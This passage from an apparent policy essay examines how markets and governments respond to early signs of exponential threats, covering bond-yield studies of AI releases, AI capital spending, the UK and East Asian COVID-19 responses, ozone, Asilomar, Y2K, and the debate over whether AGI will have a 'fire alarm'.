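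### Rival explanations for the fall

The estimated effect of AI releases on bond yields depends heavily on which models are sampled. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, to a sample that had consisted mostly of closed ones. Thirty-year yields fell by 13–18 basis points around 24 closed releases and rose by 11–15 around 23 open ones. The difference between the two groups was significant (p < 0.01), but the evidence for a rise after open releases was weaker (p-values of 0.04 to 0.08). With all 47 releases together, the effect was close to zero.

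Open and closed models use similar technology, so Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who profits from AI or how it spreads. Open models might also lead more firms to borrow for their own AI projects. But he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that didn't, the distinction that matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's results. When they added open models from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell after good news, but the result was less statistically significant. Both results are uncertain because there are so few releases and so many ways to group them.

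Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think yields could fall because investors expect faster growth. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, they argue that growth makes government debt safer, since tax revenue rises with the economy while much of government spending doesn't. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in. (Elsewhere in the same article, the figure is 101.)

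On that estimate, investors would have to expect only about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth to produce the 9-point fall in ten-year yields that The Two Cents reports for an earlier sample of 17 releases. That change in expectations is much more believable than the one in Andrews and Farboodi's model, and it has the opposite sign. But if US debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. Congress could also use the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

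Inequality could also keep interest rates low despite rapid growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if AI's gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while the people whose savings set bond prices become poorer. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found instead that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates well before it arrives. Because the result depends on the model's assumptions, the direction of yields alone can't show what investors expect.

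AI news doesn't explain the broader movement of interest rates either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates for the United States have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day windows around 26 AI release dates, four estimates based on bond prices each fell by a total of 23–35 basis points, or about 1 basis point per release. This is far smaller than the fall in yields, though the two studies use different windows and dates. One possible reason for the difference is that these estimates exclude the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, which may account for much of the fall in yields.

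Borrowing by AI companies makes yields even harder to interpret. Long-term Treasury yields had reached multiyear highs by September 2026, and MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that some observers partly blamed the large volume of bonds issued to finance AI. Yields could therefore rise because investors expect rapid growth, or because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres.

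### Spending on AI

The bond studies can't test whether investors acted during the negligible phase, because their samples begin when AI became visible. Christensen and Rudebusch show that Americans seldom searched Google for "artificial intelligence" until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, after which searches rose quickly. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was a clear early response, because it came more than three years before ChatGPT's launch. Companies are now spending much more, but they are betting that an already visible trend will continue.

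After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026), and Alphabet has raised its plan to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026). A fund manager quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2027.

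A company that plans for exponential growth can still underestimate it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had built up computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*). Tenfold annual growth is about 1.8-fold growth per quarter, and 80-fold is about threefold. If usage matched the plan at the start of the quarter, it was about 1.7 times the planned level by the end.

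Annualising a single quarter makes a temporary surge look like a trend. But growth did continue for at least some months. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

AI companies have better information than the telecom investors had, because they can measure demand for their own products. But they still have to order chips and power long before they know next year's demand. If they order too little, they have to turn customers away, and if they order too much, they could lose more than the fibre companies did, because unused fibre was still useful ten years later, while an AI chip can become outdated within a few years.

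## How governments responded to growing threats before AI

Governments can raise taxes and pass laws, so they can act before anyone has a commercial reason to. But they have to justify those taxes and laws to voters who can't see a problem yet. COVID-19 in early 2020 is the best-documented test of how governments respond to exponential growth. The UK's public inquiry alone has released more than 7,000 documents from the time, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

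Governments had less time to respond to COVID-19 than they usually have with a new technology, because cases doubled in days, while measures of a technology usually take months or years to double. In other respects, the epidemic should have been easier to deal with. A virus has no customers or investors who profit from its growth, and epidemiologists knew from earlier epidemics roughly what would happen if nobody intervened, which is much harder to know about a new technology.

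### The United Kingdom, January to March 2020

The table combines the BBC's account with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* and the published minutes of SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the UK government in emergencies.

| Date (2020) | What officials knew or advised | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 January | A medical bulletin reports 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | England's deputy chief medical officer alerts the head of an advisory group on new viruses |
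| Late January | Hubei province is in lockdown; the UK confirms its first cases on 31 January | Isolates patients and traces their contacts |
| February | The virus spreads in South Korea, Iran and northern Italy | Keeps to the same plan |
| 12 March | The UK has reported 590 cases and 10 deaths | Tells people with a new cough or fever to stay at home |
| 13 March | The true number of cases is several times higher than previous estimates | Starts to reconsider its strategy over the weekend |
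| 16 March | SAGE thinks cases are doubling every 5–6 days and wants further measures as soon as possible | Advises everyone to avoid non-essential contact and work from home if they can |
| 20 March | Pressure on London's hospitals is growing | Closes schools, pubs, restaurants and gyms |
| 23 March | SAGE estimates that the number of intensive care patients is doubling every 3–4 days | Orders people to stay at home |

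People who die of COVID-19 typically caught it about three weeks earlier, so a count of ten deaths understates a growing outbreak. If cases double every three days, they double seven times in three weeks. By the tenth death, enough people have already caught the virus to cause about 1,280 deaths, even if nobody else catches it after that day. If cases double every five and a half days, the figure is about 140.

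Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people at this stage were "really not able to conceptualise" how quickly such small numbers would become very large ones. The experiments described earlier make this plausible. But the advisers who understood exponential growth were using the wrong doubling time. A 32-fold increase takes about 27 days if cases double every five and a half days, and about 17 days if they double every three and a half. Officials who relied on SAGE's 16 March estimate would have expected about ten more days than they had. Telecom investors in the 1990s made the opposite error, assuming that internet traffic was doubling much faster than it was.

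The advisers got the doubling time wrong mainly because they had poor data. The UK could test few people, so the virus spread largely undetected. In its first report, the Inquiry criticised the lack of a test-and-trace system that the government could expand quickly, even though a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable (summarised in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*). Such a system takes months to build, so the government had to decide to build it by January at the latest, and preferably years earlier, to give SAGE a better estimate in March.

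SAGE's members were also cautious, so ministers would have been late even if they had followed the advice exactly. Containment had failed by 12 March, but the members did not advise abandoning it because they did not know how far the virus had spread. Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on it (BBC News). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, later said the scientists had been wrong to think they could time restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections (BBC News).

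### The Inquiry's findings

In *Module 2 Report*, her November 2025 statement as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Baroness Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". All four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case, and that their testing and tracing could not cope with a pandemic. She concluded that their own inaction had left them no choice by 23 March but to impose a lockdown. If they had introduced the advisory measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

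Hallett also said that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. The model divides the population of each English region by age and by stage of infection, and treats care homes separately. The researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients, test results and antibodies in donated blood. They then changed the date of the lockdown and ran the model again:

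| Lockdown | Estimated deaths to 1 July | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | not applicable |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

In this model, delaying the lockdown another week adds about 84,000 deaths, almost four times as many as an earlier lockdown prevents. A government unsure of the doubling time would therefore have had good reason to risk acting too soon rather than too late. But the intervals are wide, and an earlier lockdown might have prevented from about 21% to 67% of the deaths.

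A simple doubling calculation suggests a much larger effect than 48%. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week, so stopping the growth a week earlier should prevent about 80% of deaths, or about 70% if infections double every four days.

Care homes probably explain much of the difference. About 28% of the deaths occurred there, and in the model the virus kept spreading inside care homes after the lockdown had slowed it everywhere else. Knock and colleagues found that once an outbreak had started in a home, keeping out further infections made little difference. If an earlier lockdown had prevented none of these deaths but had reduced all others as simple doubling predicts, total deaths would have fallen by about 58% with a three-day doubling time and 51% with a four-day one. But some care home deaths were avoidable, so something else must also have contributed. One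 possibility is that fewer people would have become immune, so infections would have declined slightly more slowly.

The Inquiry's summary also wrongly attributed the figure of 23,000 to bringing forward the mandatory lockdown alone. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter to the Inquiry in February 2026, says the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Neil Ferguson, a co-author of the model, confirmed this to the regulator. A lockdown on 16 March without earlier voluntary measures would presumably have saved fewer lives, because it would have replaced a week in which the voluntary measures were already slowing the spread.

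The regulator also objected to the claim that modelling had "established" the figure. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive. But he said the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, and that omitting one model's uncertainty from a summary did not change that finding.

### The critics of lockdown

Some critics reject the Inquiry's conclusion altogether. In UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by an average of just over 3%, and a study in *Health Economics* that did not find lower excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. Sweden never imposed a lockdown and had one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe over the whole pandemic.

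These results weaken the Inquiry's figure less than they appear to. The meta-analysis, by Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, compares compulsory restrictions with recommendations. In Knock and colleagues' scenario, recommendations also come earlier, so the effect should be larger. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret because governments with worse epidemics tended to impose stricter measures, which makes strict measures look ineffective. Sweden had fewer excess deaths than most of western Europe, but many more COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020 than Norway, Denmark or Finland, which are more similar to it and imposed stricter measures.

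In a stronger objection, the statistician Simon Wood used the dates of deaths to estimate when people had caught the virus, and concluded that infections in England were falling before each of the three national lockdowns. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that questionable statistics substantially affected policy or public perception during the pandemic. Knock and colleagues disagree about the lockdowns. In their model, only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1. The two methods' estimates of when infections peaked differ by only a few days, but several measures came into force in that time.

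If Wood is right about March, voluntary measures or people's own caution had already reversed the epidemic's growth. That would weaken the case for compulsory measures but strengthen the case for introducing voluntary ones earlier. The model's scenario also included earlier voluntary measures, and Hallett thought they might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

Paton also complains that Hallett never weighed the harm caused by lockdowns against their benefits. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023), the Inquiry's counsel acknowledged severe harm to education and mental health, and a 10% fall in GDP in 2020. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because frightened people avoid restaurants even when they aren't ordered to stay at home. The Inquiry left a fuller assessment of these harms to its other reports. Its findings on deaths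 can't by themselves show that a lockdown did more good than harm, but a government that is ready to test and trace in February has less harmful options than a lockdown.

### Places that had been through it before

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, three weeks before it found its first case. By the end of January it had opened a central command centre, restricted travel from Wuhan and banned exports of surgical masks. By the end of 2020 it had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in a population of almost 24 million. It had no national lockdown that year, and its economy grew by about 3%.

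South Korea had four known cases of Covid-19 on 27 January 2020, when health officials called companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop a test. Officials approved the first test on 4 February. A large outbreak began in the city of Daegu two weeks later, and by March laboratories could test more than 10,000 people a day. South Korea recorded about 900 Covid-19 deaths in 2020, while the UK, with a population about 30% larger, recorded more than 70,000.

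Taiwan and South Korea had both recently had frightening coronavirus outbreaks. After SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, the government built the command centre it used in 2020. In South Korea, an outbreak of a related disease, MERS, killed 38 people in 2015, partly because tests were scarce and hospitals failed to isolate patients. Parliament then gave officials the power to approve tests quickly in an emergency and to trace infected people through phone and card records. Much of the two governments' speed in early 2020 therefore came from decisions made years earlier. The British government had prepared too, but mainly for influenza, and its plans assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading.

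Besides having experience of an outbreak, Taiwan and South Korea could control arrivals more easily than most of Europe, because Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed. New Zealand also acted early, though SARS had hardly touched it. When Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, announced a lockdown on 23 March, she pointed out that New Zealand had only 102 cases, but so had Italy once. British ministers could also see what was happening in Italy. New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths by the end of the year.

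Early action also had to be followed up. Taiwan held the virus back for two years, which gave it time to vaccinate people. But many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when the Omicron variant spread there in 2022, and more than 10,000 people died.

Many other governments followed the example of countries abroad. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted measures such as closing schools and banning public events. Nearly 80% adopted the same measures within two weeks in March 2020, although their epidemics were at different stages. The number of nearby countries that had already acted predicted when a government would act better than its country's cases, hospital beds or population age did.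 Strong democracies reacted more slowly and were more sensitive to what other countries did.

Copying a neighbour can be sensible, because the neighbour may know something the government doesn't, and it gives ministers political cover. But when every government waits for another to go first, they all act at about the same time, which is too late for the countries where the virus arrived first. Whitty's reluctance to be the first to abandon containment fits this pattern.

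### Ozone

Governments acted on the threat to the ozone layer before anyone could see damage. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Production had been growing by roughly 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. The gases stay in the air for decades, so their concentration would keep rising for a long time even if production stopped growing.

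The main steps came in this order:

| Date | Step | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | Laboratory chemistry and calculation |
| 1975 | Oregon passes the first ban on CFC spray cans | The same |
| 1978 | Sweden and the United States announce national bans | A 1976 review by the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supports the hypothesis |
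| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: countries agree to cooperate on research, with no limits on CFCs | Models predict losses, but nobody has clearly measured any |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | Spring ozone over one research station has fallen by roughly a third |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: countries agree to halve CFC production by the end of the century | The hole is visible, but its cause is still in dispute |
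| 1990 | Countries agree to phase CFCs out completely by 2000 | Measurements have confirmed that CFCs cause the hole |

The spray-can bans came early, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. They were also cheap, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pump sprays, some of which cost less, and many consumers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foam, where their use kept growing. World production fell in the late 1970s but was back to about its 1974 level by the mid-1980s, so the bans only delayed the problem by about ten years.

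During those years the case for acting seemed to get weaker. The National Academy's estimates of the eventual loss of ozone fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, and Britain and France, which had large producers of their own, resisted international limits. In 1984, a government that had waited for the science to settle would have thought it had been right to wait. The ozone hole was reported the next year. None of the models had predicted it, because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

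It isn't clear how much the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left it out of the negotiations because nobody had explained it. But they all knew about the hole, and two months before its discovery governments had failed to agree on any limits. Theory was probably enough to produce a cheap partial measure, and a visible shock probably helped produce the expensive one.

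The protocol was also the kind of decision Collingridge favoured, because it was easy to change. Scientific panels reviewed the evidence regularly, and countries could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFCs were never regulated and production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, two-thirds of that world's ozone was gone. With the protocol in place, scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066, almost a century after the first warning.

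### Asilomar and the year 2000

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Scientists largely complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on safety rules. They decided that most experiments could resume, with stricter containment for the riskier ones. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

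Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, most of them depended on public money, and no industry had grown up around it yet. A pause therefore disrupted little and was easy to enforce. The feared microbes never appeared, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. The warning now looks like a false alarm for most of the restricted experiments. It delayed some researchers by a year or two, and it may have prevented the harsher laws that several American politicians were considering.

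The year-2000 problem had a fixed deadline rather than exponential growth. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, which meant that many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, when correcting it would have been cheap, but most organisations started work only in the mid-1990s. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

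Critics concluded that much of the money spent on Y2K had been wasted. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems. Most cases of early action lack this kind of comparison with a similar place that did nothing, and here it counts against the most alarming predictions. But the comparison is imperfect, because countries that started late often depended less on computers, and they used software that foreign suppliers had already corrected.

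The Y2K faults that engineers missed show what repairs prevented elsewhere. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The US military lost data from some spy satellites for several days. The danger was real in important systems, but many organisations probably paid to check equipment that they could have repaired after it failed. Even though everyone knew the date decades ahead, most of the work began in the five years before 2000.

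### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published the largest collection of ignored warnings. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease, and a second volume in 2013 added leaded petrol, tobacco and others. The longest delay was over asbestos. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the harm done by its dust in 1898, and the UK completed its ban in 1999. *Late lessons* repeatedly found that officials had enough evidence to justify at least cheap precautions decades before they acted.

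The editors chose these cases because the warnings had proved right, so the collection has the same selection problem as a list of famous exponential trends. To address this, the second volume includes a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of 88 cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms. They judged only four to be false alarms: a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

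The swine flu case shows that responding to a false alarm can harm people. After an outbreak at a US army base killed one soldier, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Several hundred of them developed a form of paralysis linked to the vaccine, and some died.

Four false alarms out of 88 doesn't mean that only 5% of warnings are false, because the list contains only alarms that critics complained about and leaves out the many warnings that faded before anyone regulated anything. Hansen and Tickner also had to decide which unresolved cases to count, and a critic of regulation would have decided differently. If nearly all regulated risks do turn out to be real, officials may be waiting for too much proof, because a sound policy can produce many unnecessary responses, as the earlier worked example showed.

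### How the cases compare

Doubling time alone does not explain how early governments acted. Taiwan acted early against the same fast-spreading virus that the UK was slow to address, and the response on refrigerators and foam was slow despite a long doubling time. Governments and scientists acted earliest where the first step was cheap or a similar threat had recently hurt them. But these are famous cases, and there are too few of them to separate the effects of cost, experience and opposition.

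| Case | Doubling time or deadline | Response time | Visible sign | Cost of acting | Opposition | Prior experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, UK | About 3–4 days | 2–3 weeks until deaths fell; months to build up testing | Deaths and crowded hospitals, March 2020 | Very high by late March | Concern about the economy and personal freedom | Plans mainly for influenza |
| COVID-19, Taiwan and South Korea | Days without controls | Days to weeks, after years of preparation | Few local cases when they first acted | Moderate: travel limits, testing, loss of privacy | Limited | SARS in 2003, MERS in 2015 |
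| Ozone | About 7 years before 1974 | About 10 years from treaty to peak chlorine; decades to recover | Antarctic hole, 1985 | Low for spray cans, higher for other uses | CFC producers and some governments | 1970s debate over supersonic aircraft and ozone |
| Asilomar | None established | Immediate pause; 2 years to formal rules | None | Delayed experiments | Some scientists | Laboratory infections |
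| Year-2000 repairs | 1 January 2000 | Several years | Scattered early failures | About $100 billion in the US | Little by the late 1990s | Routine software errors |

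## What makes people act on a warning signal

In February 2020 all four UK governments knew what the new virus could do but did little. People can fail to act on a correct warning because they miss it among other warnings, they don't want to be the first to react, or nobody is required to respond.

### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack in December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for months. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and officers in Washington took the request for ordinary, if thorough, spying, though in hindsight it looks like preparation for an air raid. Wohlstetter called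 the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the evidence that pointed elsewhere "noise". She concluded that the Americans had enough signals but could tell them from the noise only afterwards.

In late November 1941, Washington warned its Pacific commanders that war could come at any moment. The army commander in Hawaii, Walter Short, believed the warning but prepared for sabotage rather than an air attack. His men parked their planes close together so that guards could watch them, which made the planes easier to bomb.

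A hypothetical example shows why noise is so hard to overcome. Suppose an analyst sees 1,000 reports, of which 10 matter. The analyst flags nine of those 10, but also 10% of the other 990. Of the 108 flagged reports, 99 are noise, so a minister who ignores a flagged report will be right more than 90% of the time.

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the management scholar Igor Ansoff examined how firms respond to early warnings. The 1973 oil embargo had shocked large companies, even though some of their managers had forecasts of it on their desks. Ansoff thought planners wait too long because they want a threat to be concrete before they plan for it. He distinguished five levels of knowledge about a threat. At the lowest level, managers sense only that a threat exists. They then learn its source, what form it will take, how they could respond and, finally,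 what the response would achieve.

Ansoff proposed that a firm should respond more strongly as it learns more about a threat. While its sense of the threat is vague, it can watch more closely and look for its own weak points. Once it knows the source, it can become more flexible, for example by finding a second supplier. It should commit to a specific countermeasure only when it can describe the threat. The early steps are much like the preparation in the earlier worked example, which cost 0.2 and kept a later response possible.

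Responding in stages doesn't help if the last stage takes longer than the time that remains, because the firm then has to begin that stage on weaker evidence. Ansoff recognised that time may run out before a firm knows enough, but he supports his argument with examples and doesn't test whether firms that respond in stages do better.

Ecologists have statistical tests that can warn of a sudden shift, but these tests don't detect a smooth exponential. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, deals with systems that tip suddenly from one stable state into another, such as a clear lake that turns murky. Near the tipping point, the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. In a simple model, a fraction α of each disturbance remains one period later, and the variance of the fluctuations is σ²/(1 − α²), where σ² is the variance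 of the random shocks. As α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples and successive measurements become more alike, which an observer can notice before the lake turns murky. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage has no stable state to lose, and the percentage fluctuations around its trend don't have to change as it grows, so the tests can show nothing unusual even while it grows fortyfold.

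### The smoke-filled room

People who have noticed a signal may still wait to see what others do. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room and then let smoke in through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and others sat in groups of three in which nobody knew about the experiment. The researchers ended the experiment after six minutes.

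Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those with the passive actors. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups of three (38%). If each member had decided independently and been as likely to act as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups.

Latané and Darley thought that each student saw that the others seemed calm and took this as a sign that the smoke was harmless, while the others were doing the same. Psychologists call this "pluralistic ignorance".

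Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, ran a similar experiment with a real fire alarm, complete with siren and flashing lights. Their 150 participants did a dull picture-matching task, either alone or next to one other person. That person was an actor, who either ignored the alarm or walked out. Half of the participants did all this in virtual reality, where fewer of them left. The table compares the other half with the students of 1968. (The 2016 counts follow from the study's totals and odds ratios.)

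| Company | Reported the smoke, 1968 | Left after the alarm, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 of 24 (75%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Passive actors (two in 1968, one in 2016) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| An actor who left | not tested | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Two others who knew nothing | 3 of 8 groups (38%) | not tested |

The main 1968 result therefore held up almost half a century later, with a much clearer signal than smoke. Nearly nine in ten participants in the real room said afterwards that the alarm had seemed realistic.

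A review of other emergencies, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), found a weaker effect. It combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people, and on average the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the emergency was dangerous, and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those who had company. When he was large, and so more dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%.

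Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be helped?*, used security-camera footage of real conflicts in city streets to study how likely it is that anybody helps, which matters more to a victim than what any one bystander does. Somebody intervened in nine cases out of ten, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts*, although the researchers counted even a calming touch as an intervention. Crowds made help more likely. This can happen even if each person is reluctant, because in a crowd of ten people who each have a 20% chance of helping, somebody will help 89% of the time.

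Smoke from a vent is more ambiguous than a street fight, however, because it might be steam. In the groups of three, company reduced even the chance that anybody would act. An exponential trend is similarly ambiguous while it is still negligible, because a calm observer can always say that it will level off. People may also leave a technical matter to those who seem to understand it. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators* found that people were less willing to help in a cardiac arrest when they thought somebody more competent was present. Experts may depend less on the crowd. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites a study in which they relied less on information from others than untrained people did.

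### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when they hear it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so no one will look foolish. He predicted that no event short of AGI itself would make it socially acceptable in this way to act on concern about AGI.

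One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky also argued that every achievement in AI is open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He added that some of the signs leading researchers said they were waiting for, such as knowing how to build AGI with their current tools, would come only at the very end. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted a passage saying that people who put off acting until they felt certain would, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's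 essentially over".

Yudkowsky picked flight and fission as examples of surprises, but other technologies have been forecast as 50 years away for much longer than 50 years. Flight and fission were also single breakthroughs. Nobody in 1901 had a steadily doubling series of measurements like METR's time horizons. Such a series gives an observer more evidence than Wright had, but people can still dispute where the trend will level off and at what point the technology becomes dangerous.

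In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed that fear of embarrassment makes groups slower to act, but denied that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. She argued that concern normally builds in steps. Somebody remarks on a smell, somebody else goes to look, and each person who takes the danger seriously makes it less awkward for the next. The ozone layer and recombinant DNA both received plenty of attention without a single moment at which worry became respectable. She saw the absence of an alarm as a reason to read the available evidence and correct for the group's bias towards calm, but not to act on any suspicion at once.

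Grace also wasn't sure that fear of looking afraid explains the smoke experiment. The students who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire, and suggested it was steam, smog or a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Many harmless actions, such as wearing a cape or being the first to dance, feel just as difficult in front of other people, so people may simply dislike standing out.

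The experiments support Grace's view of literal fire alarms. If an alarm made it socially safe to leave, one person ignoring it shouldn't have kept 22 of Kinateder and Warren's 25 participants in the room. One person walking out seems to have prompted others to leave, as her account of gradual escalation predicts.

Grace also suggested that alarms work mainly where an authority has decided what people must do when they hear one. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, bus passengers stayed in their seats while smoke surrounded the bus and a siren sounded. The first of them got up only after a recorded voice told them to go to the nearest emergency exit. The passengers already knew they were in an evacuation experiment. The voice came after the smoke and the siren, so some might have left at that point anyway. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had the same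 idea as Grace and pointed out that schools drill children to obey alarms.

Government behaviour gives Yudkowsky more support. Most rich countries adopted the same COVID-19 measures at about the same time, as if officials had been waiting until it was safe to be seen acting. The history of ozone policy suggests that the gradually growing concern that Grace describes may be enough to prompt cheap measures, while expensive ones may more often need a shock that everybody sees at once.

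Yudkowsky was also right that people would keep disagreeing about the signs. Another sign he listed was that researchers would find an AI impressively smart in conversation. A later reader wrote that ChatGPT seemed to meet this description, and asked whether that made it an AGI or his own perception was wrong.

### Somalia, 2010–2011

Famine relief has something close to an official fire alarm. The UN and aid agencies declare a famine in an area only if at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In an area of a million people, that is 6,000 deaths a month. The declaration therefore confirms a disaster that forecasters should have seen coming much earlier.

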